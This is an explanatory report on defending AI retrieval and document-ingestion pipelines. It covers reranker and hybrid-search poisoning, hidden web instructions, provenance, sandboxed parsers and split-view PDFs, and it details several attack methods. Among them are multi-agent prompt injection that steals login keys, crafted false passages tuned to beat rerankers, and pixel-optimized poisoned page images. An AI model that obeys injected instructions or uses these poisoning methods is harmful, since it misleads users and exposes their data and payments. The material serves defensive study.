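A model that retrieves a hostile file won't necessarily follow its instructions. In one test, researchers put a malicious email in a real employee's mailbox from the Enron email collection and asked AI agents ten common questions. A single GPT-4o agent ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of trials. When several agents shared the work, they ran it in 80% of trials, and the code stole the user's login keys. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted another agent and never received the email itself. GPT-4o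 dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the retrieval results don't depend on which chat model a company uses.

### Rerankers and hybrid search

Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or hybrid search, two common additions to retrieval systems. A reranker is a second model that compares the question with each candidate more carefully and reorders the results. Hybrid search combines keyword matching with embeddings.

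Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that rerankers trained only on harmless documents blocked many existing attacks. Plain injected instructions produced the attacker's answer to 67.2% of questions without a reranker, and to 2.4% or 4.6% with one, depending on the reranker. Part of the defense was to add the user's question to every candidate document, which removed the advantage of malicious documents that repeated the question.

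The researchers then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. They had a language model write false passages in a confident, encyclopedic style, with the wrong answer in the first sentence. The passages succeeded 63% of the time, and changing about 1% of the characters to suit a known reranker raised this to 72.2%. Both figures are for five malicious documents per question, but a single document still succeeded 58.6% of the time.

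*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between attacks in product search. Texts that a language model had written and refined got the attacker's product recommended in about 40% to 54% of cases. Fixed instructions to override the model's task succeeded in about 15%, partly because they made the product description a worse match for the search.

Hybrid search is also vulnerable. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added five documents that repeated a question and contained an injected instruction. At least one reached the top ten for every question in one scientific dataset and for 91% in another. For longer questions, repeating just two randomly chosen words was enough 39.5% of the time, and repeating four was enough 89.5% of the time. Blocking documents that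 share many words with the question can stop the attack, but it can also remove many legitimate results.

This hurdle matters much less for a split-view document. An invoice whose extracted text contains a false total is already about the right supplier, so a question about that invoice should retrieve it without any trigger, and there may be no competing document. Yang and colleagues' results support this indirectly. False passages written without any attempt to improve their ranking still produced the wrong answer 37% of the time without a reranker and about 28% to 30% with one.

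### Removing hidden instructions from web content

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tests three lightweight defenses on web and social media content. Its benchmark has 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, each with a harmless counterpart. The test system retrieves five chunks by default and prompts the language model not to follow any instructions in them.

The first defense, sanitizing, removes hidden elements and risky attributes from HTML and Markdown before indexing. The second, Unicode normalization, removes invisible characters and replaces some look-alike characters with standard ones. Under the third, a citation rule, every sentence of the answer must cite a retrieved passage, or the model has to write it again. The table shows how often the model followed the injected instruction.

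| Where the instruction was | No defense | Sanitizing | Normalization | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels (ARIA) | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
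| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Sanitizing and normalization work on different hiding places, so an operator needs both. The table doesn't show the effect of the citation rule alone, but neither of the other defenses did much about screen-reader labels, so the rule probably accounts for most of the drop from 9.6% to 5.1%. Guo and Wei also report that the rule reduced how often instructions in visible text were followed by 78%. Sanitizing can't remove those instructions without removing part of the page.

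Sanitizing added only about 3% to the processing time, and together with normalization it reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. On 2,350 real web pages with planted instructions, all three defenses together cut the instructions' success rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. Instructions adapted to get around the defenses succeeded 5.4% of the time.

The benchmark also includes about 200 pages of PDF text and of titles and descriptions from SVG images, but the published results don't report them separately, so the results are weak evidence about PDFs. The success rate counts only cases where the model obeys instructions. A citation rule would not catch a false invoice total, because the model could cite the extracted text accurately.

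### Who can write to the source?

An operator can often reduce the risk more by choosing sources carefully than by filtering their text. The main question is who can add text to each source.

| Source | Who can add text | What the operator can usually verify |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Site owners, people who post comments, and anyone who hacks the site | The web address, but rarely the author |
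| Mailboxes | Anyone who knows the address | The sender's domain, if the mail server checks it |
| Supplier portals | Anyone with a supplier's login | The account that uploaded the file |
| Shared drives | Employees, and guests with editing rights | The account that last changed the file |
| Curated archives | A few editors | Who approved the file, and which version |

Public web pages already contain injected instructions. Google searched Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, for known prompt injection patterns. Many matches were false alarms from articles about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, the real ones included pranks, search engine optimization, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious attacks. Google said the malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against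 AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most were simple, but a search for known patterns would tend to miss more original attacks.

Requiring a login makes an attacker easier to trace but doesn't make a file safe. A supplier with a valid account may have a motive to submit an invoice with a false total, and criminals can steal the account. An employee who saves a supplier's PDF to a shared drive makes an outsider's file look like an internal document, and the record of who last changed it shows only the employee's name.

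Curated archives are the safest of the five, because someone approves each document. But an editor who checks only the visible page would approve a split-view document, so editors should also check the extracted text, at least for documents used to make payments or legal decisions.

### Provenance records and access rules

A provenance record shows where a chunk came from and how the pipeline processed it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, store each chunk with its document's identifier, source and version, its ingestion batch, its parent chunk and the version of the embedding model. The parser's name and version are just as important in a pipeline that parses files. The record should also keep the original source when someone copies a file, so that a supplier's PDF on a shared drive is still identified as coming from the supplier.

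Provenance records let an operator restrict which sources the assistant uses for a task. A company could let the assistant search email for general questions but take payment amounts only from approved accounting records. A false total in an emailed invoice would then not affect the amount paid. However, correct provenance shows only where a document came from, so it doesn't protect against a source that is dishonest or that an attacker has taken over.

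Access rules also limit how far a malicious document can spread. If the system retrieves only documents that the person asking is allowed to open, a file in one employee's mailbox can't affect anyone else's answers. This doesn't protect that employee, though. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, could steal data that the victim was allowed to see.

Operators can also keep new documents out of search results until they pass a check. Xu and colleagues tested this with an overloaded checker. When documents became searchable before the check, malicious ones appeared in a median of 34 retrievals. Hiding documents that had not passed within a set time reduced this to 7. Checking every document first reduced it to zero, but new documents then took about 6 seconds to become searchable. Few companies need an invoice to be searchable within seconds, so checking first is usually better.

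The check works only if it recognizes the attack. The zero comes from a simulated checker that made no mistakes. A real detector the team tested caught 125 of 128 attacks of a familiar type but only 4 of 64 attacks of another type.

### Cleaning the index

Suppose a company learns that its extractor has been returning text that is invisible on the page, and that a new version fixes this. Installing the new version protects only future documents. The company also has to:

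1. Find every chunk that the old version produced.
2. Hide those chunks from search, then delete them.
3. Parse the original files again with the new version.
4. Split the new text into chunks and embed them.
5. Delete stored answers that relied on the old chunks.

If the company recorded each chunk's parser version, the first step is a simple search. Otherwise, it has to guess from dates or reprocess everything. If it also kept the old extracted text, it can compare that with the new text and look for changes in amounts, names or whole sentences. This helps identify which documents contained hidden text and which answers may have been wrong. Many differences will be harmless, such as changed line breaks.

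Sometimes the company knows only that one source was malicious. Removing everything from that source is quick but can discard many harmless items. In a test by Xu and colleagues, removing items by source, by batch or individually caught all the malicious ones. About 83% of the items removed by source were harmless, compared with 43% by batch and none individually. Individual removal requires reliable records and evidence of exactly which items are malicious.

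If the only clue is a wrong answer, the company can start with a log of the chunks used for each answer. It should then test related questions too, because Xu and colleagues found that text written for particular questions also appeared for 12% to 38% of other questions on the same topic, but for none of 40 unrelated ones. *CleanBase* (2026) instead compares the documents in a collection with each other to find malicious ones, but a single invoice with a false total might not stand out.

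Hiding the chunks before deleting them stops the harm while the slower deletion continues. Deletion seems reliable. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records in 270 trials across five vector databases, and none appeared in the top 40 results afterwards. For some cloud services, the researchers had to wait a few seconds before checking.

The same researchers' experiment doesn't show that deleted text still affects answers. They argue that a deleted record still influences searches because the results change after its removal. But removing one of the top five results necessarily changes the top five, and their main comparison removed records from outside the top five. An old backup is a more practical danger because restoring it can bring back the deleted chunks. The company should keep a list of deletions and apply it whenever it restores a backup.

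Cached answers can also bring back the problem. Some systems use a semantic cache, which stores each question with its answer and returns that answer when someone asks a sufficiently similar question (*Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026). The same cache can serve multiple users (*From Similarity to Vulnerability*, 2026), so an employee could receive the false total even after the company has corrected the index. If the cache doesn't record which chunks each answer used, the safest option is to clear it completely.

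False answers may also have spread into reports, emails and an agent's saved notes. If an employee saved an AI-written summary to a shared drive, the pipeline may have indexed it as a new document. Parsing the original invoice again won't correct that summary, so the company has to search for it separately.

Cleaning up after remote code execution has to go further. The attacker may have changed any chunk or provenance record that the parser's account could write to, so the company should build a new index on a clean machine. It can trust the original files for this only if the parser's account had no permission to change them, which is a good reason to keep originals in storage that the parser can only read.

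A company that kept only the extracted text can delete bad chunks but can't replace them, because the text may not record what was visible on the page. A company that keeps the originals should restrict who can open them and do any reparsing in a sandbox, because the files may still contain exploits. If privacy law or a contract requires it to delete an original, it should usually delete the file's chunks and cached answers too.

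## What does a sandbox around the parser stop, and what still gets out?

A sandbox can stop a hijacked parser from reaching the rest of the machine and the company's network. The parser can still return harmful text, because the sandbox has to let its text output through. How much a sandbox prevents depends on its type and on which files, passwords and network connections the operator leaves inside it.

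### From a separate process to a virtual machine

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network and start other programs. Each request to the kernel is a system call. The kernel can access everything on the machine, so an attacker who has taken over a parser may next look for a flaw in the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel the attacker can still reach.

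The simplest protection is to run the parser in a separate process, as Apache Tika's server now does for every parsing request. Running that process under an account with few permissions keeps the parser from opening files it doesn't need. But an attacker who takes over the parser can still make any system call, and ordinary accounts can exploit many kernel flaws.

A system-call filter blocks the calls a parser doesn't need, such as those that start other programs. Linux has a standard mechanism for this, seccomp, but developers have to work out which calls to allow. If they block too many, the parser crashes on harmless files. *Threadbox* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2025) reports that only about 1% of packages in four operating systems directly use seccomp or one of two similar mechanisms.

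A container gives the parser its own view of the files, network and running processes, so it can't see most of the host machine. But containers share the host's kernel, and one kernel flaw may be enough for an attacker to escape.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the parser and the real one. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, gVisor looks up the answer in its own table and makes no call to Linux. It makes a few real calls when it needs something from the host, such as the document itself. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker has to exploit both gVisor and Linux to escape, and the two share no code. gVisor's developers also wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory corruption. The disadvantages are that programs that read and write many files run more slowly, and programs that need unusual Linux features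 may not run at all.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The processor separates it from the host, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. Many engineers consider this the strongest of these options, but each microVM uses its own memory and takes time to start.

WebAssembly can create a smaller sandbox inside a process. It is an instruction format that restricts code to its own block of memory and the functions that the surrounding program provides. If a developer compiles an image decoder written in C to WebAssembly, a memory error in the decoder can't overwrite the rest of the program's memory. The decoder can still corrupt its own memory and return false results, and a flaw in the software that runs WebAssembly could let an attacker escape the sandbox. This approach suits a single decoder better than a whole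 office suite, which needs files, fonts and many system functions.

### Settings that matter as much

A container that holds no credentials can protect a company from data theft better than a virtual machine that holds its cloud password. The parser doesn't need credentials, so an operator can give it the file, collect the text, and keep every password outside the sandbox.

Blocking all network connections is safer than allowing a list of approved sites. Docker Sandboxes, which isolates AI agents and other programs, applied its list to web traffic but not to DNS, the system that finds the network address for a name (OSV, *CVE-2026-12039*, 2026). A program in the sandbox could put stolen data in a name under an attacker's domain and look it up, which would send the name to the attacker.

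Cloud machines have an internal address that provides information about the machine, sometimes including temporary credentials. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends blocking this address. Programs in Google's gVisor sandboxes can't get this information from the host by default. MicroVMs provide stronger isolation, but the operator has to add a network rule to block the address.

The parser should have read-only program files and a small temporary folder that the operator deletes after each document. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists a flaw in Gotenberg, a document conversion service, that allowed some conversions to read any file in the server's temporary folder. On a busy server, that folder might hold other people's documents. With a separate temporary folder for each document, an attacker could have read only their own files. Version 8.32.0 fixed the flaw.

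Limits on time and memory don't necessarily protect the disk. Apache Tika's developers don't consider it a security flaw if a document can fill the temporary folder. From version 4.3.0, operators can also limit the temporary files that Tika itself writes, but not those written by third-party libraries it uses.

Using a new sandbox for each document prevents one file from affecting the next, but it takes extra time and computing resources. According to Google Cloud, a gVisor sandbox starts in less than 200 milliseconds and a microVM in one or two seconds. For 100,000 documents, startup would take less than 6 hours in total with gVisor and 28 to 56 hours with microVMs, divided among the company's machines. Each microVM also uses 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core. Email usually arrives slowly enough that this overhead doesn't matter. A company with a large backlog could instead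 use one sandbox per supplier, so that a hostile file could affect only documents from the same supplier.

### Sandboxes for rent

Cloud providers now sell much of this as a ready-made service. On 22 June, AWS (2026) introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which give each user or job a separate small virtual machine. AWS's *Serverless ICYMI Q2 2026* says that sessions share no kernel or resources. InfoQ (2026) compares the service with Google's sandbox for AI agents, which uses gVisor, and Microsoft's Azure, which uses virtual machines based on Hyper-V.

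AWS and Google mainly promote these products for running code that users or AI agents write. The products also suit document parsing, since a hijacked parser is in effect running an attacker's code. Google Cloud lists processing external media among the uses for its sandboxes. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) reports that Google already uses gVisor when it scans Gmail attachments for viruses.

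AWS can preserve a session's state and resume it later, which is convenient for a person writing code. With a parser, this would also preserve anything a hostile file had planted, so the operator should discard each session instead.

Pipelines that run OCR on graphics processors (GPUs) have fewer sandboxing options. Google's microVMs don't support GPUs. Its gVisor sandboxes support some GPU models but don't protect against every flaw in the GPU's driver. An operator can avoid much of this problem by rendering the pages in a sandbox without a GPU and passing only the images to the OCR model.

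### Chrome's rule of two

Sandboxing everything is expensive, so developers need a way to decide which code requires it. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, use a simple rule. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code should combine no more than two of these:

- input from an untrustworthy source
- a language that allows memory corruption, such as C or C++
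- high privilege, such as access to all of a user's files

Each item makes an attack easier or its result worse. Hostile input gives the attacker a way in, an unsafe language makes a bug more likely to let them run code, and high privilege lets that code do more. When the developers wrote the document, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs seemed to involve memory corruption.

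A document pipeline can't avoid untrustworthy input, so it has to use a parser written in a safe language or reduce the parser's privileges. A package's name doesn't always show which language its parser is written in. PyMuPDF is a Python package, but its engine is written in C. Chromium's developers treat such wrappers as unsafe, and give the example of an Android image decoder that looks like Java but runs C++.

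Following Chromium's rule would not have prevented most of the parser flaws that researchers have found in AI pipelines since 2025. The affected parsers are written in Java or Python, which Chromium's developers consider safe, so the rule would allow them to run with high privilege. The rule is meant to reduce memory errors, but document pipelines need a stricter version that reduces a parser's privileges whenever its input is untrustworthy, whatever language it is written in.

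Chromium does not fully follow its own rule, because its network process on Windows is written in C++, handles untrusted data and has no sandbox by default. Chromium's developers would like to give each website its own network process, but worry that the browser would need too many processes. Isolation is easier on a server that parses documents, because nobody is waiting for a page to load.

### Dangerzone assumes that the parser will fall

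Dangerzone is a free program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation that lets journalists open suspicious documents. Its design assumes that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the software that reads the file. Métaireau and colleagues, who work on Dangerzone and gVisor, describe how it limits the damage:

1. The program starts a container that has no network access and none of the user's files.
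2. The container starts a gVisor sandbox, which also has no network access and has a read-only file system.
3. Inside the sandbox, LibreOffice or PyMuPDF opens the document and converts each page to pixels.
4. The program outside the sandbox receives the pixels and makes a new PDF from them.

Before version 0.7.0, released in 2024, Dangerzone used a container without gVisor. The container had no network access or special permissions, but the document software could still make most system calls to the real kernel, and an attacker who escaped would have had access to the user's personal files. gVisor blocks direct access to the kernel, and on some Linux systems the container now also runs under a different identity from the user's.

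The first published flaw in Dangerzone was in its command-line version, which printed messages from the sandbox directly in the user's terminal (the text window for typing commands). Terminals treat some character sequences as instructions, so an attacker who had taken over the sandbox could fake messages or change the window's title. OSV's *CVE-2023-39342* (2023) gives the flaw a severity of only 3.6. Version 0.4.2 fixed it by making the output safe to print. The fix was useful again in April 2026, when researchers found that similar sequences could attack iTerm2, a popular terminal for Macs. Dangerzone's *April is the cruelest month* (2026) shows the program replacing these sequences with harmless symbols.

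Dangerzone's developers released version 0.8.1 in December 2024 because of three flaws in a media library inside the sandbox. Dangerzone (2024) described such flaws as "expected" and said they would be dangerous only if combined with a sandbox escape. The developers knew of no escape that affected the program. A year later, Dangerzone's *Pwning Santa before the bad guys do* (2025) offered rewards for hostile documents that could read secret files at three depths. A file in the inner sandbox, where the developers expected someone to succeed, earned $300, one in the container $1,000 and one on the host machine $1,700. The developers acknowledged that these amounts were far too small to attract someone with a valuable kernel exploit. They meant the contest to find simpler mistakes in Dangerzone's own code.

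On 29 April 2026, researchers published a Linux flaw called copy.fail, which lets any ordinary account take full control of Linux systems released since 2017. Dangerzone's developers ran the exploit in their sandbox and it failed, because gVisor doesn't include the kernel feature that contains the flaw. A plain container that allowed this feature would have left its host vulnerable. This was a single exploit, tested by Dangerzone's own developers, but the result follows from gVisor's design, because an attacker can't use a Linux flaw in a feature that the sandbox never passes on to Linux.

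The program outside the sandbox also needs protection because it handles the sandbox's output. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone receives favorable audit* describes a recommendation to restrict that program's permissions on Macs for this reason.

### A PDF that went around Apple's sandbox

Attackers don't have to break a sandbox if another program parses the file outside it. In 2020, Apple gave the iPhone BlastDoor, a sandboxed service that processes incoming messages. Apple's *BlastDoor for Messages and IDS* explains that the service parses and converts untrusted data, and checks its output with memory-safe code. It also uses separate instances for known and unknown senders. Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, found that BlastDoor handled "almost all" parsing of untrusted data in iMessage.

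NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, exploited the exception with FORCEDENTRY, which targeted a Saudi activist in 2021. Apple wanted animated GIFs to repeat endlessly, so a program outside BlastDoor processed every incoming file whose name ended in .gif. Beer and Groß (2021) explain that this program ignored the name when determining the file's format. NSO sent a PDF with a .gif name and could then attack Apple's PDF parser without the target clicking anything.

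The PDF contained an image in JBIG2, a compression format for scanned pages. An integer overflow made the decoder reserve too little memory. Apple's parser did not run JavaScript, but JBIG2 can combine parts of an image with logical operations, and the attackers used more than 70,000 such commands to build a small computer. Removing JavaScript therefore does not always prevent an attacker from running complex code.

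The program that processed the GIFs had its own sandbox. Beer and Groß (2022) found that the attackers escaped it using only logic bugs (mistakes in what a program allows), without further memory corruption. Apple fixed the JBIG2 flaw in September 2021 and moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor in iOS 15.

AI pipelines can have the same gap. An operator might sandbox the text extractor but leave format detection, thumbnail generation or virus scanning outside. To close the gap, the operator has to list every program that reads the file, including those that run before the main parser.

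### Threadbox confines only the parsing thread

Moving a parser into a separate process can mean rewriting an application. Alhindi and Hallett developed Threadbox to avoid this by restricting a single thread, one of several tasks a program can run at the same time. The developer adds a line of code that lists what the thread may do, such as read files or use the network. Threadbox adds checks to the Linux kernel, which shuts down the whole program if the thread tries anything else. Threadbox has only seven permissions, and a learning mode records which ones the thread uses.

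The researchers tested Threadbox on a simple PDF reader they wrote in Java. The reader used an old version of iText, a PDF library with an XXE flaw similar to Tika's. With seccomp, they would have had to allow 25 system calls for the parsing thread. With Threadbox, the thread needed two permissions, one to read files and one to communicate with other programs on the same machine, which it used to display the text.

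A normal PDF opened correctly. A malicious one tried to contact an attacker's server, which required the network permission, so the reader shut down before it could connect. The researchers did not test an XXE attack that reads a local file. Threadbox would presumably allow it, since the thread has permission to read files and Threadbox can't limit that permission to particular files.

Threadbox slowed the tested programs modestly, but the researchers did not measure its effect on the PDF reader's speed. On a small web server, it cut requests per second by 12%, from about 460 to 404. (The paper's figure of 13.8% is the drop as a share of the lower number.) The typical response took 2 milliseconds longer. In a file-transfer program, receiving text, a file or a folder took 1.7% to 3.5% longer.

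Threadbox has several weaknesses as protection for an ingestion pipeline:

- All threads in a program share its memory. An attacker who runs code in the parsing thread could read passwords there, or alter data that a less restricted thread will use.
- Shutting down the whole program stops the attack but also interrupts every other document in progress. Someone could send hostile files just to keep the service offline.
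- Operators have to build Threadbox into the Linux kernel themselves, and its developers say it is still at an early stage.

A separate process avoids the first two problems, so it is the better choice for a new pipeline. The Threadbox idea is more useful for older applications that would be hard to split up.

### Ways out that need no kernel flaw

Some escapes result from how the operator configured the sandbox. If an operator makes a host folder available inside the sandbox, the parser can read it, and gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* classifies this as intended behavior. Exposing the control connection of Docker, the container software, is a worse mistake because anything that can use this connection can create a new container with no sandbox around it.

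A sandboxed parser may also have access to databases, storage drivers and other services outside the sandbox. Google Cloud warns that these need their own protection, since an attacker could exploit a flaw in one of them. Virtual machines can have similar gaps. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported a since-patched flaw in Anthropic's Claude Cowork that let an agent in a virtual machine read and write files across the user's Mac.

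Neither gVisor nor virtual machines fully prevent side-channel attacks, in which code infers secrets from the behavior of a shared processor. These attacks are difficult, and parsers with passwords within reach are usually easier targets. A company that handles very sensitive documents could still parse strangers' files on a separate physical machine.

### Three files in the same sandbox

The table below compares three hostile files, assuming the pipeline still runs the old, vulnerable versions of Tika and Unstructured. They are a PDF with an XXE attack in its form, an email whose attachment name contains a path out of the temporary folder, and a split-view invoice that shows one total and stores another.

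| Control | PDF with an XXE attack | Email with a path in the attachment name | Split-view PDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process with time and memory limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Account with few permissions | Blocks files the account can't read | Blocks folders the account can't change | No effect |
| Container, gVisor or microVM | Hides the host's files | Keeps the written file inside the sandbox | No effect |
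| No network | Blocks requests to other systems | Stops planted code from contacting the attacker | No effect |
| No passwords or company files inside | Leaves little worth reading | Leaves little for planted code to steal | No effect |
| Read-only program files | No effect | Stops the email from replacing programs | No effect |
| New sandbox for each document | Hides other documents | Removes the written file afterwards | No effect |
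| What can still get out | Any file the parser can read, as extracted text | Whatever text the attacker wants | The false total |

None of these files attacks the kernel directly, so replacing a well-configured container with gVisor or a microVM would make little difference at first. The replacement would matter if code from the email ran and then tried to escape.

The XXE attack can succeed even with the network off, because a local file's contents can leave in the extracted text, the one channel the sandbox has to keep open. Apart from fixing Tika, the best protection is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. An operator can test for this leak by placing a harmless file with a unique marker inside the sandbox and raising an alarm if the marker appears in extracted text.

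The settings work much better against the email. If the program files are read-only, the attachment can't replace them, and the parser will probably report an error instead. The attacker may still be able to write to the temporary folder or the folder where the parser saves its results. If the results contain only text, this gains the attacker little, because they could have written any text in the email. It is more serious if the results also include the sender's name, because the attacker could make the email appear to come from a trusted supplier. The program outside the sandbox should therefore record where each document came from before the parser opens it.

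A hijacked parser could also attack the main program through the results it returns. Python's standard tool for running work in separate processes, multiprocessing, returns results as pickled objects, which the parser could use to run code outside the sandbox. Returning plain text or JSON with a size limit avoids this, but the main program still needs to check the values. Chromium's developers give the example of a valid file path that leads to the wrong folder. Logs need checking too, because Tika's can contain text from the document, including terminal control codes.

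The split-view invoice passes through every control because the parser only reads one file, makes ordinary system calls and returns a short piece of text. Even if the parser ran on a separate machine with no network, the assistant would still report the wrong total.

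## Does rendering pages or changing the parser make ingestion safer?

Rendering every page and reading only the image keeps most hidden or false text from the model, which no sandbox can do. But this takes much longer than extracting text, and it exposes the renderer's flaws to hostile files. Changing the parser can remove some flaws that let a file take over a machine, but it rarely stops false text in a PDF from reaching the model.

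### Reading the picture instead of the stored text

A renderer draws the page, and OCR software or a vision-language model reads the result. If an attacker has altered a font's ToUnicode table, the model still gets the letters a person sees, because the renderer doesn't use that table. Text off the page or behind another object doesn't appear in the image. All four families of extraction gap depend on the text stored in the file, so Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defense against them if the pipeline uses it consistently. Rendering helps least with reading order, because a model can still read across two columns instead of down each one.

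Rendering a page as a picture helps only if the picture replaces the stored text. GPT-5.4 and Claude accepted false text even though they probably also received a picture of the correct page.

A service can also lose this protection without notice to users. On one-page PDFs, none of the 25 gaps worked in Gemini 3's web chat. When Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the page with the attack, none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120, including all the overrides and all the hidden-text methods. Gemini may switch to text extraction for long files because rendering costs more, but the test can't confirm the reason.

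An attacker could therefore avoid the protection by adding a long appendix, and an ordinary annual report might already be long enough to avoid it. A company with its own pipeline can render every page, however long the document is. A company that relies on a vendor should include a long document in its tests.

Rendering is less reliable for Office files because the image depends on the program that renders it. Li used two rendering engines, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and one of them misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet. In another example, a Word paragraph reads "the contract is valid" and a floating text box contains the word "not". Programs may place the box in different positions, which can change the sentence a person reads.

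A picture also doesn't help against text that is really on the page. A model can still follow an instruction printed in plain view.

### What rendering costs

Liu and Ming timed rendering and OCR on 4,722 academic papers. The two steps together took more than 20 seconds per PDF on average, so 100,000 similar papers would need over 550 hours of processing. Page images also lose structure that an extractor can preserve, such as table cells.

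Rendering also runs code that attackers like to target. A renderer has to draw the shapes in a font, which a text extractor can ignore. Google's Chrome browser long relied on FreeType, a font library also used in PDFium and MuPDF. Röttsches, Sheeter and Brokaw write in *Memory safety for web fonts* (2025) that font flaws "have repeatedly reached end users" despite Google's testing. Fonts are hard to test automatically because they can contain small programs, and a random change usually makes the font invalid, so the test stops before it reaches the deeper code. One serious flaw in FreeType's support for color fonts took more than 10 months to find.

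Rendering pages to avoid false text gives attackers more ways to exploit the machine, so a pipeline that does this should render them in a sandbox.

### Poisoning a collection of page images

Some retrieval systems never extract text. They store a picture of each page, convert it to an embedding, and give a vision-language model the pictures closest to the question. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked such a system in *One Pic is All it Takes* by adding one altered page to a collection of 1,000.

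The attack starts with an ordinary page that is irrelevant to every question. A program calculates which small pixel changes would bring the page's embedding closer to the target question's, and which would make the answering model more likely to give the attacker's answer. It then changes the pixels slightly to serve both goals, giving retrieval twice the weight. It repeats this 250 times, keeping each pixel value within 8 of its original value on a scale of 255 so that the page still looks ordinary.

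These calculations require full access to both the embedding model and the answering model, a setting researchers call white-box. The table shows how often the search returned the altered page in that setting. The ranges cover three answering models.

| Embedding model | One target question: ranked first | One target question: in the top five | Any question: ranked first | Any question: in the top five |
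|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

CLIP is an older, general-purpose model, while the other two are better suited to searching documents. An attacker who knows the models can therefore target a particular question on all three systems, but disrupt every question only on the one that uses CLIP.

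The attack mostly failed without access to the models. Pages optimized for other models never reached the top five. In a simpler method, the researchers asked GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw a page for one question. Gemini's pages ranked first in 60% to 100% of tests but had little effect on the answer. GPT-5's pages influenced the answer more but ranked first in only 20% to 40%. The researchers attribute this partial success to readable text in the pictures, so a person who looked at the page might notice the false claim.

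The attack assumes white-box access, which is realistic for an insider or for an outsider who learns which open models a company uses. In a small test, retrieving five pages instead of one stopped the attack on ColPali and GME, even when the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, but it did not reliably protect CLIP. Asking another model to check the answer worked until the researchers designed the attack to fool that model too.

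This is not a strong reason to prefer text retrieval, which attackers can poison under easier conditions. Chang and colleagues needed only the embedding model's public interface to get a malicious document into a text retriever's top five results. A pipeline can also avoid the attack on image retrieval by converting page images to text with OCR and indexing the text.

### Parsers with fewer features

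A company might change parsers because the new one has fewer features, is written in a memory-safe language, or lacks a known flaw in the old one. These changes protect against different things.

A parser can't have a flaw in a feature it doesn't support. Apple's Lockdown Mode applies this idea to fonts. Its "Safe Font Parser" for WebKit, Apple's browser engine, supports only some font features, according to comments by Apple's Scott Perry in *Rewriting Apple’s TrueType Hinting Interpreter in Swift* (2026). Dropping a feature can also close an extraction gap, since an extractor that ignores ActualText labels can't return a false one.

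Removing features from a parser also breaks some harmless files, even when the features seem obsolete. Fonts can contain hinting programs, which adjust letter shapes to fit a screen's pixels. Modern screens mostly don't need them, but Perry says at least one East Asian font uses hinting to put the strokes of its characters in the right places. A parser without hinting would draw those characters incorrectly, and OCR might then misread them.

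A document pipeline can often accept this more easily than a browser can, because its operator knows roughly what documents to expect. A company that indexes invoices can choose a parser that doesn't support scripts, XFA forms or embedded files, and set aside any document that needs them.

### Parsers in memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language prevents most of the errors that let a file overwrite memory. Developers on two large projects have replaced old font code with memory-safe code without breaking ordinary documents.

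Perry's team at Apple rewrote the program that runs hinting instructions in Swift, replacing the C version in the autumn 2025 releases. The new version had to draw every letter exactly as the old one did. To test it on realistic documents, the team reduced 10 million PDFs to 4,200 that exercised the same code. The Swift version is 13% faster on average.

Chrome has replaced FreeType with Skrifa, a library written in the memory-safe language Rust. Skrifa covers only the parts of FreeType that Chrome's graphics library uses, so it has fewer features. Röttsches and colleagues report that automated testing found 39 bugs in the new code between June 2024 and March 2025. None were critical to security, though they could cause drawing errors or controlled crashes. This is the assessment of Chrome's own developers, but it is consistent with Rust's design, which aims to prevent memory errors.

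The protection covers only the rewritten code. Apple fixed CVE-2026-86950, a memory flaw in another part of the code that draws letters, about a year after its new hinting program appeared.

Memory safety did not prevent the flaws in Tika and pdfminer.six, which are written in memory-safe languages. Chrome's plan for its new font code, *Upcoming roll-out plans for the Rust-based secure font stack in Blink*, includes running some font tasks outside the sandbox. That may suit code that only reads fonts, but not a document parser.

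### Switching to escape a known flaw

Switching parsers is most useful when a flaw has no fix yet. It protects against that flaw immediately, as long as the new package doesn't contain the old parser. But the new parser has flaws of its own, some probably unpublished, so the benefit may be temporary.

Switching parsers also changes which split-view tricks work. In Liu and Ming's tests, pypdf was exposed to 20 of the 25 gaps, PDFMiner to 17, OpenDataLoader to 11 and LlamaParse to 10. The last two did better partly because they failed to convert some test files, and the researchers did not count those failures as gaps. A company switching from pypdf to LlamaParse would probably receive less false text but might lose some real text.

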